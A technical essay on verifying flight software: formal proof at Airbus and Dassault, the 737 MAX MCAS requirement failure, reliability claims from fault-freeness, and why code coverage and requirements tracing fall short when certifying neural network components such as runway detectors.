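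In the newer Airbus process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, proof could verify about 90% of the implementation of a small example from a real project. About 90% of the proofs ran automatically once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants. Assembly code and unusual C still needed tests. Airbus had set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but had not reached that target in 2018. Brahmi and colleagues were confident of a 50% gain in productivity on the first two projects, but had no definite measurements yet.

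### Robustness analysis at Dassault

Since 2004, Dassault Aviation has experimented with using proof to check whether the flight control software of its Falcon business jets copes with abnormal inputs. A tool generates the C code from a model, and the analysed units average about 50,000 lines. Engineers attach a few hundred assertions to the model, about 90% of which are simple ranges. One might state that the number passed to a square-root function is never negative. To represent abnormal conditions, the engineers widen the input ranges and check whether every assertion still holds.

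At Dassault, abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof established the rest. An expert took about a month to set up the analysis, mostly to find extra assertions that specified what the numerical library functions return. The model verification team could then rerun the analysis itself, until a large change to the algorithms required the expert again. Checking the assertions by hand had taken about a person-month for every release, so the analysis saved no effort on the first release but roughly a person-month on each later one.

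The saving is plausible, but it comes from automating engineers' analysis rather than from replacing tests. Dassault had always relied on engineers' reasoning because it judged that tests of broken internal assertions would be costly and inconclusive. Its experience shows that a tool can take over this tedious analysis, which is easier to accept than giving up a test on the real computer.

Developers without such experience have few public examples to follow, so in 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write some. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system, and describes the evidence each could supply for DO-178C's verification objectives. The study was not meant to be a complete certification effort, so it can't show whether proof is cheaper than testing or finds more faults.

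### When the requirement is wrong

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was part of the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines made the nose rise too easily at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. In simplified form, its requirement was:

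- If the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the sensor shows a high angle of attack, move the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°.
- If the pilot trims the other way and the reading is still high five seconds later, do it again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21° too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure.

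All four DO-333 activities could have succeeded on this software. The code did what the requirement said, the requirement covered every reading, the command depended on one sensor as the designers intended, and no stray code was involved. The mistake was in the hazard assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unintended activation and counter it promptly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time. Boeing rated the failure as major in normal flight, two classes below catastrophic, so the rule against single failures causing a catastrophe didn't require it to use both sensors.

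Tests derived from the same requirement would have passed too. A flight simulation with a faulty sensor and all its alarms might have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to run it.

Another case besides the 737 MAX is the Airbus A330 that suddenly pitched down near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, injuring more than 100 people. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes the accident to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data. A proof that the code followed that algorithm would not have prevented the accident.

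### Assumptions, compilers and tools

Some of the best evidence on how proved software can still fail comes from outside aviation. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Researchers had proved all three correct. The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. In one program, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the real network could. In another, the build tool could report a successful proof if the solver crashed.

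These were research prototypes that had not been through anything like DO-178C's reviews. An avionics developer would have to justify the assumption about the network in writing, which would give a reviewer the chance to reject it. Still, the study shows both the value and the limits of proof, because ordinary testing and code review found faults only outside the proved parts.

A proof about C code does not cover the compiler, which may turn a correct multiplication into a wrong one. Developers of level A software usually compare source and compiled code to trace one to the other, and choose compiler options that keep the two similar. An alternative is to use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. In 2018 Airbus was moving CompCert into operational projects, which lets Airbus skip the usual comparison and still optimise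 the code. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with random programs. About six years of processor time found no wrong-code bugs in the verified part of the CompCert compiler, although earlier runs had found some in parts that the proof didn't cover. They found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler they tested.

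CompCert's guarantee holds only if the program never does anything that CompCert's own definition of C leaves undefined, such as dividing an integer by zero. Under that definition, a signed integer wraps round when it overflows, so CompCert would preserve an error like the one that threatened the airspeed function. The proof tool at Airbus assumes that overflow can't occur and that pointers refer to separate pieces of memory, so the analyser Astrée checks both assumptions. Another tool, Fluctuat, checks that rounding errors are small enough for the prover to treat floating-point numbers as exact. The developer has to make sure that every assumption the tools rely on is checked.

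Proof tools can have faults too. Souyris and colleagues explain that Airbus qualified its prover, Caveat, by running it on a representative set of cases and checking that it gave the expected results. Confidence in the proof therefore depends partly on tests of the prover. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study from 2014 to 2016, which the agency commissioned because formal tools had rarely been qualified.

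Souyris and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep many tests. A new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software, and long software test campaigns expose defects in the hardware. If proof replaced most of the tests, engineers would find those defects later.

### Adding failure-free hours to a proof

Proof and testing can also jointly support a single numerical claim. Someone who starts from near ignorance about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing can give it only even odds of surviving another *t* hours. A proof justifies more initial confidence because it makes it plausible that the program has no dangerous fault, in which case it will never fail from that cause, however long it runs.

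Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how much this helps. Let *p* be the probability, judged before the test, that the program has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have one, it fails at some rate *λ* and survives *t* hours with probability *x* = e^(−*λt*). After *t* failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next *t* hours is

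*F* = (1 − *p*)(*x* − *x*²) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*)

The numerator is the probability that the program is faulty, survives the first *t* hours and fails in the second *t* hours. The denominator is the probability that it survives the first *t* hours, whether or not it is faulty.

Nobody knows *λ*, so the cautious choice is the value that makes *F* largest. A fault with a very high rate would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one with a very low rate is unlikely to matter in the next *t* hours. The worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative of *F* to zero gives *x* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*), and putting that back into the formula gives

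largest *F* = (1 − √*p*) / (1 + √*p*)

With *p* = 0.9, this is 0.0513 / 1.9487, or about 2.6%. The most dangerous fault would cause a failure about once every 1.4*t* hours.

The result can't get worse if the rate could take many values instead of a single unknown one. The averages of *x* and *x*² then replace *x* and *x*² in the formula. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so spreading the rates can only lower *F*. Strigini and Povyakalo prove the same thing for past and future periods of different lengths.

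They count demands instead of hours, but the formula is the same. From their graph they read a survival probability above 95% for *p* = 0.9 and above 80% for *p* = 0.5, and the formula gives 97.4% and 82.8%. The same method covers longer and shorter futures:

| Belief that no fault exists | Worst-case chance of failure in the next *t*/10 hours | In the next *t* hours | In the next 10*t* hours | Ever |
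|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.37% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.035% | 0.25% | 0.72% | 1% |

The drop from 50% to 2.6% comes entirely from the initial belief, because both calculations use the same number of hours. With *p* = 0, the worst case would offer no protection.

The worst-case reasoning matters because a guess that looks pessimistic can be far too optimistic. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no fault, and assumes that if it does have one, every probability of failure per demand from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A faulty system would then fail on half of all demands on average. But 1,000 successful demands would rule out nearly every such system, so the assessor would calculate the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 as about 1 in 18,000, compared with 1 in 38 in the worst case.

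### How this fits airliners

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this reasoning explains how aviation certification already works. The 71 objectives at level A can't show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but they can make people confident that the software has no dangerous fault. Flight tests add perhaps 1,000 failure-free flights. That is far too few to give confidence for the life of an aircraft type, but a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet, and so on.

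This account of what regulators believe makes sense of a practice that otherwise looks indefensible. It is less reassuring about the first months of service. If the first few aircraft make 10,000 flights in six months, they fly ten times as much as the flight tests did. The worst-case chance of a catastrophe in that period is 7.3% with 90% belief, and still 0.72% with 99%. Passengers on the first aircraft depend almost entirely on the initial judgement. The Lion Air crash happened about 17 months after the 737 MAX entered service.

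Whether a 90% chance that software has no relevant fault is enough over an aircraft type's whole life depends on what one compares it with. A fleet that flies 60 million hours at the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of suffering that particular catastrophe. A 94% belief that the software has no relevant fault matches this without any testing. But if ten separate programs each had an independent 90% chance of being free of such faults, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten were. Strigini and Povyakalo also expect that regulators and the public would want a limit on how bad any fault could be. A 10% chance of software that fails on one flight in a hundred would be unacceptable, and failure-free flights rule out a failure rate that high.

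Littlewood and Rushby combine the two kinds of evidence differently, by testing one part of a system and analysing another. They consider a reactor protection system like Sizewell B's, in which either a complicated channel or a very simple one can shut down the reactor. Statistical testing can show that the complicated channel fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Analysis supports a claim that the simple channel has at most a 1% chance of containing any fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complicated one does, so the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

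Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, although it wasn't for the student programs that Knight and Leveson tested. Two faulty programs tend to fail together on difficult inputs, but whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. The channels can still share a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add another 10⁻⁵ for such common causes, which brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. About half of the remaining risk therefore comes from mistakes that neither the tests nor the proof would reveal.

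### Who can justify the 90%

A successful proof does not by itself justify a 90% belief, because the belief also depends on the requirements, the assumptions about the environment, the compiled code and the tools. Suppose an assessor has no doubt about the proof and is 97% sure of each of these four things. If the doubts about them are independent, the assessor can be only 89% sure that all four are right.

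Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a simple, thoroughly analysed channel could merit a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, which means 99% to 99.99% belief that the channel is perfect. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they use the most cautious value.

Defect counts give a rough estimate of how likely a program of a given size is to have no defects. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, knew of no better results than those of Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British company. Praxis recorded 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a 27,000-line helicopter landing system (about six defects) and 0.04 per thousand in a 100,000-line smart card project (about four). If defects occur at random at the lower rate, a program of *n* thousand lines has none with probability e^(−0.04*n*), which falls to 90% at about 2,600 lines. The dozen-line elevator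 function would almost certainly have none, while a 500,000-line flight control program would be expected to contain 20.

This overstates the danger of the large program, because most defects can't cause a catastrophe. If only one in fifty could, the limit would rise to about 130,000 lines. But Ladkin doesn't say what fraction could, and the limit depends heavily on that fraction. The figures are also more than 20 years old, and better tools may have lowered them since.

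Strigini and Povyakalo see two ways to support the belief that a program has no faults with data. An organisation could point to a series of similar products that it built in the same way and that had no faults. Or it could estimate how many faults its programs contain before verification and what share of them verification catches. Both are difficult because nobody can be certain that an old product was fault-free, even if it ran for decades without failing. Ladkin cites a study of IBM software from the late 1970s in which a third of the reported faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

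Strigini and Povyakalo replace "no fault" with "a failure rate close to zero", a claim that long service can support. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* later develops the same idea using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. For now, Strigini and Povyakalo think the approach suits organisations that already collect detailed data on their own products. Such an organisation could justify 90% for a small, stable kind of program that it has built many times. It would have much more trouble justifying that figure for a new function like MCAS, whose main risk lay in a requirement with no track record. The argument also needs software that could plausibly be free of faults, so it cannot be used for a learned component already known to make some errors.

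Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met all seven of DO-178C's objectives for reviewing low-level requirements, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of a flaw in those requirements. Because the answers would be opinions, they also proposed counting how many such systems had flown without a failure of that kind. If a system fails even once, its *p* drops to zero and the claim for that system no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, because engineers already react this way when software they had believed to be nearly perfect fails.

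## Why requirements tracing and code coverage fail for learned components

Reviews, tests and proofs all compare a program with something a person wrote down, but nobody can write down enough to fully specify a component that finds runways in camera images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) study a landing system in which a neural network locates the runway's four corners in a single image from the approach. Conventional code can then calculate the aircraft's position from those corners and the known geometry of the runway. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a similar system, in which the network performs only one step and ordinary algorithms track the corners from frame to frame.

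### What the requirement leaves out

The high-level requirement is easy to write. For example, the software shall place each corner within two pixels of its true position whenever the selected runway is in view. The limit is this tight because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and according to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

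A programmer can't write code from that requirement, because it doesn't define which pixels belong to a runway. "A long grey strip with white markings at each end" also fits some roads and taxiways, and it excludes a runway under snow. Each correction brings new exceptions. People recognise runways easily, but nobody has written a complete rule for recognising them from pixel values, so developers train a network instead. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls this the problem of specifiability, since conventional development depends on capturing the requirements correctly and completely.

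No added sentence can fix the definition of a runway, but some gaps in requirements are more ordinary. About 64% of the images that Valentin and colleagues used came from airports with parallel runways, where one image can show two or three. "Find the runway" doesn't specify which one, so the team painted a small coloured square in the corner of these images: red for left, blue for right and green for centre. A careful reviewer could catch that omission in any requirement and fix it with one sentence about the selected runway.

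Developers use labelled examples instead. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) treats the datasets for a system that recognises airport signs as high-level requirements, because the data define the system's behaviour. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) uses the data in place of low-level requirements. Either way, the data need parent requirements, just as an executable model does. Without them, an image with a corner marked in the wrong place would be correct by definition.

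Dmitriev and colleagues wrote requirements for their datasets. The images had to come from three named airports, in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day, and from set ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. A reviewer can check all of these requirements, but they only describe the conditions in which the camera took the pictures and don't define what a sign is.

### No reason for any single weight

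An engineer can point to any line of the elevator code and name the requirement it serves. A weight in the runway network can be explained only by the fact that its value helped lower the loss on the training images. Another training run would have produced a different value. Valentin and colleagues trained one version of their network from scratch five times, and the average error on test images was close to 7.4 pixels each time. Many sets of weights perform about equally well, so no requirement could determine the right value for an individual weight.

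To get around this problem within DO-178C, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, considered treating the weights as parameter data, a category for configuration tables and databases that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. The elevator's table of deflection limits could also be parameter data. But DO-178C then requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. An engineer can check each elevator limit against the strength of the tail, but can't check weights one by one because a single weight has no comparable meaning.

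Dmitriev and colleagues propose training the network before the software process begins and handing it over as a design model. The network then serves as the low-level requirements, and the code traces to it. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything, and they conclude that a learned component can meet every level D objective under the existing rules. This is a sound reading of the standard, but it works only because level D has so few requirements. From level C upwards, the developer must also verify that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and they accept that people can't review a network's weights for those properties.

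The aviation industry has reached much the same diagnosis. In 2021, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International published a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which compares existing standards with the way developers build learned components. EUROCAE's announcement of the statement describes it as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee's later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reduce the gap to three contrasts:

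- Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data.
- People design conventional software so that other people can understand and audit it, but they can't directly understand the design of a complex network.
- Source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design that training produces does not.

Losing traceability also makes unintended behaviour harder to find. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* points out that training can introduce such behaviour and that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent it.

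### One image covers all the code

DO-178C's other safeguard against unintended behaviour is structural coverage. The code that runs one layer of a simple network looks roughly like this:

```
for (int j = 0; j < n_out; j++) {
    float sum = bias[j];
    for (int i = 0; i < n_in; i++)
        sum += weight[j][i] * in[i];
    out[j] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

Each pass of the outer loop computes one neuron. If one neuron's sum is positive and another's isn't, a single image executes every statement and produces both outcomes of every decision. Each decision contains only one condition, so the same image also satisfies MC/DC. A network with random weights, which couldn't find a runway, would achieve the same full coverage.

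Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the systems they tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. The same input activates four of them when *t* = 0, for 67% coverage, but only one when *t* = 0.75, for 17% coverage.

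DeepXplore alters an image until several networks trained for the same task give different outputs, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs did not activate. A difference probably means that at least one network is wrong, and nobody has to label the image to find it. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

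Later researchers added stricter criteria, some of them modelled on MC/DC:

| Criterion | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push every neuron's output above a threshold at least once |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of *k* sections of every neuron's output range |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push neurons outside their expected output range |
| Sign-sign coverage | For every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, show that a change of sign in the first can on its own change the sign of the second |

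Sign-sign coverage treats a neuron in the earlier layer as the condition and a neuron in the later layer as the decision. There are a million such pairs between two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) groups neurons to make the criterion usable on large networks.

The analogy with MC/DC is also loose, because a neuron's value (the "decision") can change sign when none of its inputs (the "conditions") do. For example, if a neuron computes 3*a* − 2*b* from two neurons in the layer before, the result is 1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, but −1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. A true-or-false decision can't change unless at least one of its conditions does. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds criteria for such cases, based on how much a value changes.

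### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

DeepXplore found thousands of errors, and its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones. But the tool was also searching for inputs on which networks disagreed, so its success doesn't show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the fault detection reported earlier probably came more from the search for adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a network, than from high coverage.

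Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between neuron coverage and fault detection on eight networks that recognised handwritten digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They made 2,095 test suites by altering images with two standard attack methods, adding a term that rewarded the attack for activating more neurons. They counted how often the images fooled the network. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with fault detection in only two of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, both from the same digit network under the same attack. The correlation was negative in 33. Test suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural-looking images.

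Part of the negative result may come from the method. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average without the extra term, and on 35% at the term's highest setting. An attack that must also activate neurons has less freedom to fool the network. The study is therefore good evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage, which Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against. It is weaker evidence against measuring the coverage of tests chosen for other reasons, as DO-178C requires for code.

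Two other studies come closer to that use, with no better results. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images for one network. Sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial images (correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several criteria with the faults that selected test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

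Code coverage was useful on the HETE-2 satellite because Dupuy and Leveson could compare each unexecuted piece of code with its purpose. Even a criterion with a better correlation would not allow this comparison for a learned component, because an inactive neuron has no documented purpose. It might respond to snow on the runway or to nothing useful, and the developer has no requirement to consult. Without traceability, structural coverage therefore loses most of its value.

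### Work since 2025

Some newer criteria drop the threshold. One of them, NLC, measures how widely neurons' outputs spread across the tests and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For example, if two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests.

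NLC's inventors avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but the final score then depends on the order of the tests. Running the tests with 5 and −5 first gives a final score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding tools that generate tests.

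Valentin and colleagues instead tried to recover some meaning from inside the network by breaking its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in images from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services, and as style otherwise. In the examples they displayed, content patterns responded to features such as runway edges and threshold markings, while style patterns responded to textures and rendering artefacts. Content patterns accounted for about 82% of what the network's final step relied on.

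A reviewer can look at the image patches behind each pattern, which neuron coverage doesn't allow. But the measure doesn't yet separate good networks from bad ones. The version trained from scratch scored 80%, almost the same as the main version, although its average test error was 7.4 pixels rather than 4.4. The split between content and style is also relative, because the team divided the patterns at the median, so half count as content in any network.

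### Checking that the aircraft runs the trained network

Conventional methods do solve one half of the problem. Developers train a network in a large software framework, usually on powerful servers, and then convert it to code for a flight computer. The trained network is a complete specification for the conversion, and engineers can trace each of its operations to the code that performs it.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, define success as semantics preservation, which means that the converted network still meets every accuracy limit that the trained one met. Let *f* be the right answer for an input, *f*₁ the trained network's answer and *f*₂ the answer on the aircraft. Then

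|*f*₂ − *f*| ≤ |*f*₁ − *f*| + |*f*₂ − *f*₁|

If the trained network's worst error on the test images is 1.8 pixels and the limit is 2, the converted network's output may differ from the trained network's by at most 0.2 pixels. Engineers can measure this difference without knowing the corners' true positions.

The two answers rarely match exactly because computers round. A common 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 gives the same result. But if the computer adds the two ones first, the total is 16,777,218. A network adds up long lists of products, and a compiler or graphics processor may add them in a different order from the training framework.

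Hardware causes other differences. Some processors multiply and add in one instruction that rounds once, while others round after each step. Some keep intermediate results at higher precision until the compiled code stores them in memory, which rounds them. Developers may also choose a less precise number format to save time and memory.

Reproducing the trained network's output bit for bit would mean copying the training framework's order of operations and its use of the hardware, which takes a lot of work and must be redone when the framework changes. Valot and colleagues allow a margin instead. They tested this approach on two models for helicopters, one of which estimates the aircraft's weight. For that model, the strictest accuracy limit allowed a difference of up to 0.008. Over 4,288 samples, C code on an embedded processor differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007, less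 than a ten-thousandth of that limit. A 16-bit format with 11 significant bits also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits failed, with a difference of 0.02.

They still had to rebuild the network by hand in SCADE, because the weight model uses an operation that no code generator they considered supported. Their margin covers only the samples they ran, and they suggest that later research could prove it for all inputs. Even a tiny difference can matter if the system reports a runway only when a score exceeds a threshold, because an image with a score close to the threshold could get the opposite answer.

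These problems and their remedies are familiar. But a faithful conversion also preserves the network's mistakes, so if the trained network misidentifies a taxiway as a runway, the software on the aircraft will too.

### Judging a frozen network by its behaviour

Some engineers think the difficulty is overstated. At an industry panel that Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future*, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described a frozen network as "same input, same output every time". He would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how it is implemented. The slides from SAE International and EUROCAE similarly state that, once deployed, "an ML model is software" and is either correct or incorrect.

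Ford is right about determinism, which lets engineers repeat a failed test exactly. His approach works best when engineers can check a component's answers against another method. Collins spent more than a year with the FAA on its first certifiable learned component, which calculates the best cruising altitude. Ford said this was not a new capability, so engineers presumably have other ways to calculate the altitude and can compare the results on as many inputs as they like.

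He also said that machine learning opens up tasks "we couldn't model analytically". Those tasks have no second calculation to compare the output with. A tester can judge a runway detector only on images where someone has established where the runway's corners are. Nobody has the definition of a runway that would be needed to call the detector correct on all other images.

Determinism doesn't fill that gap, because an aircraft almost never receives exactly the same image twice. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Valentin and colleagues use, has more than 362,000 digits. The elevator tester can't try every input either, but the requirement specifies a straight line between 250 and 300 knots, and a reviewer can confirm that the code has no special case within that range. One test at 275 knots can therefore stand for the whole range. Nothing comparable lets a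 test on one runway image stand for similar images, since even a slightly darker photograph reversed the driving network's steering. Judging a runway detector by its behaviour therefore means estimating how often it is wrong, using images already shown to be a fair sample of real approaches.

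## What test data can show about a learned component

A sample of images can be fair only relative to a stated set of conditions, which developers call the operational design domain. For a learned component, this domain partly replaces a detailed requirement, because it determines which images the developers must collect and which situations the component may face in flight.

### Writing down the domain

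Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapt a table format from ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles. Each row names a condition, gives its values and marks them as included or excluded. For a learned component they add two columns, one for how the values are distributed in operation and one for the sensor that supplies them. An invented table for a runway detector might begin like this:

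| Group | Condition | Status | Values | Expected in service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Runway surface | included | asphalt, concrete | 80% asphalt | airport database |
| Scenery | Snow on the runway | excluded | any | | airport report |
| Environment | Visibility | included | 5 km or more | under 8 km on 10% of approaches | weather report |
| Moving objects | Aircraft on the runway | included | none or one | one on 2% of approaches | traffic data |
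| Component inputs | Distance to the runway | included | 1 to 5 km | evenly spread | GPS |

The developer is claiming that the detector works under any combination of included values, such as a concrete runway with another aircraft on it in 5 km visibility. The crew must not use the detector where an excluded value applies. Any condition without a row is assumed to be irrelevant, and the developer has to justify that assumption. This table has no row for dirt on the lens, for example.

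A table written for the whole aircraft may not suit the component. Werner and colleagues tried the format on collision-avoidance software in which one network gives only vertical advice. The system's table lists altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet for both aircraft, but that network depends on the difference between them, so its table has to cover the differences.

### Complete and representative data

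The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to be complete and representative. Data are complete if they include examples from every part of the domain, and representative if the examples occur in the same proportions as in operation.

Making a test set both representative and complete can be difficult because the two aims can conflict. If 1% of approaches are in fog, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only 100 foggy ones, which may be too few to show how the detector performs in fog. Adding 2,000 more foggy images makes the set more complete but less representative. Engineers can meet both aims by measuring the error rate in each condition separately, then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs.

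Establishing whether the data are complete is harder. EASA (2024) announced the results of MLEAP, a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied how to approve machine learning. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness in *MLEAP Final Report*. They tried academic methods and commercial tools on data for three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft and keeping drones from colliding.

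No method could isolate the effect of even a few of those factors, and the results for speech were useless. Galibert and colleagues still found the methods useful for organising an expert's assessment. A claim that the data are complete therefore depends on expert judgement, much as a claim that conventional requirements are complete depends on reviewers.

### How combinations multiply

In Dmitriev and colleagues' airport sign example, three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day make 48 combinations. Dividing distance, height and sideways offset into ten intervals each raises the number to 48,000. Adding ten yes-or-no conditions, such as a wet lens or a sign in shadow, would raise it to about 49 million.

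Even a component without a camera can have this problem. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured data coverage for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending:

| Quantity | Range | Number of intervals or values |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
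| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 kinds | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed encounters that physically can't end in a near-collision. For example, an aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet per minute can gain only about 533 feet in the ten seconds before closest approach. If near-collision means within 100 feet, it can't get that close to an aircraft more than 633 feet above it. They also removed encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

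The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.6%, because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The method's main benefit is the list of missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues say that the final reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. That is doubtful for aircraft that are moving apart. If the pilot is descending away from another aircraft and the network wrongly advises a climb, the advice creates the danger. The earlier, much larger reduction also leaves out every encounter with a climbing or descending aircraft, so a real certification project would have to restore those encounters.

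Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even full coverage would show little about whether the network behaves correctly. A combination counts as covered once one data point falls inside it, whether or not the network gives the right advice there.

### How many images a claim needs

The zero-failure formula for test hours also works for images, as long as each image is drawn independently from the conditions in which the component will operate. To show an error rate below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, the component must process about 3,000 images without an error. A small team could collect and label that many.

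A learned component that processes 10 camera images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision counted as a failure and the limit were 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the error rate would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Showing this by testing would require about 10¹⁴ images without an error. The test would last 3 billion hours, as for the elevator software, but someone would also have to label each image with the right answer. At a minute per image, labeling would take about a billion person-years.

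Extrapolation can reduce the number of test images needed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a tool, RoMA, that makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to those scores and uses it to calculate how often they would cross a threshold, even if none did in the sample. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

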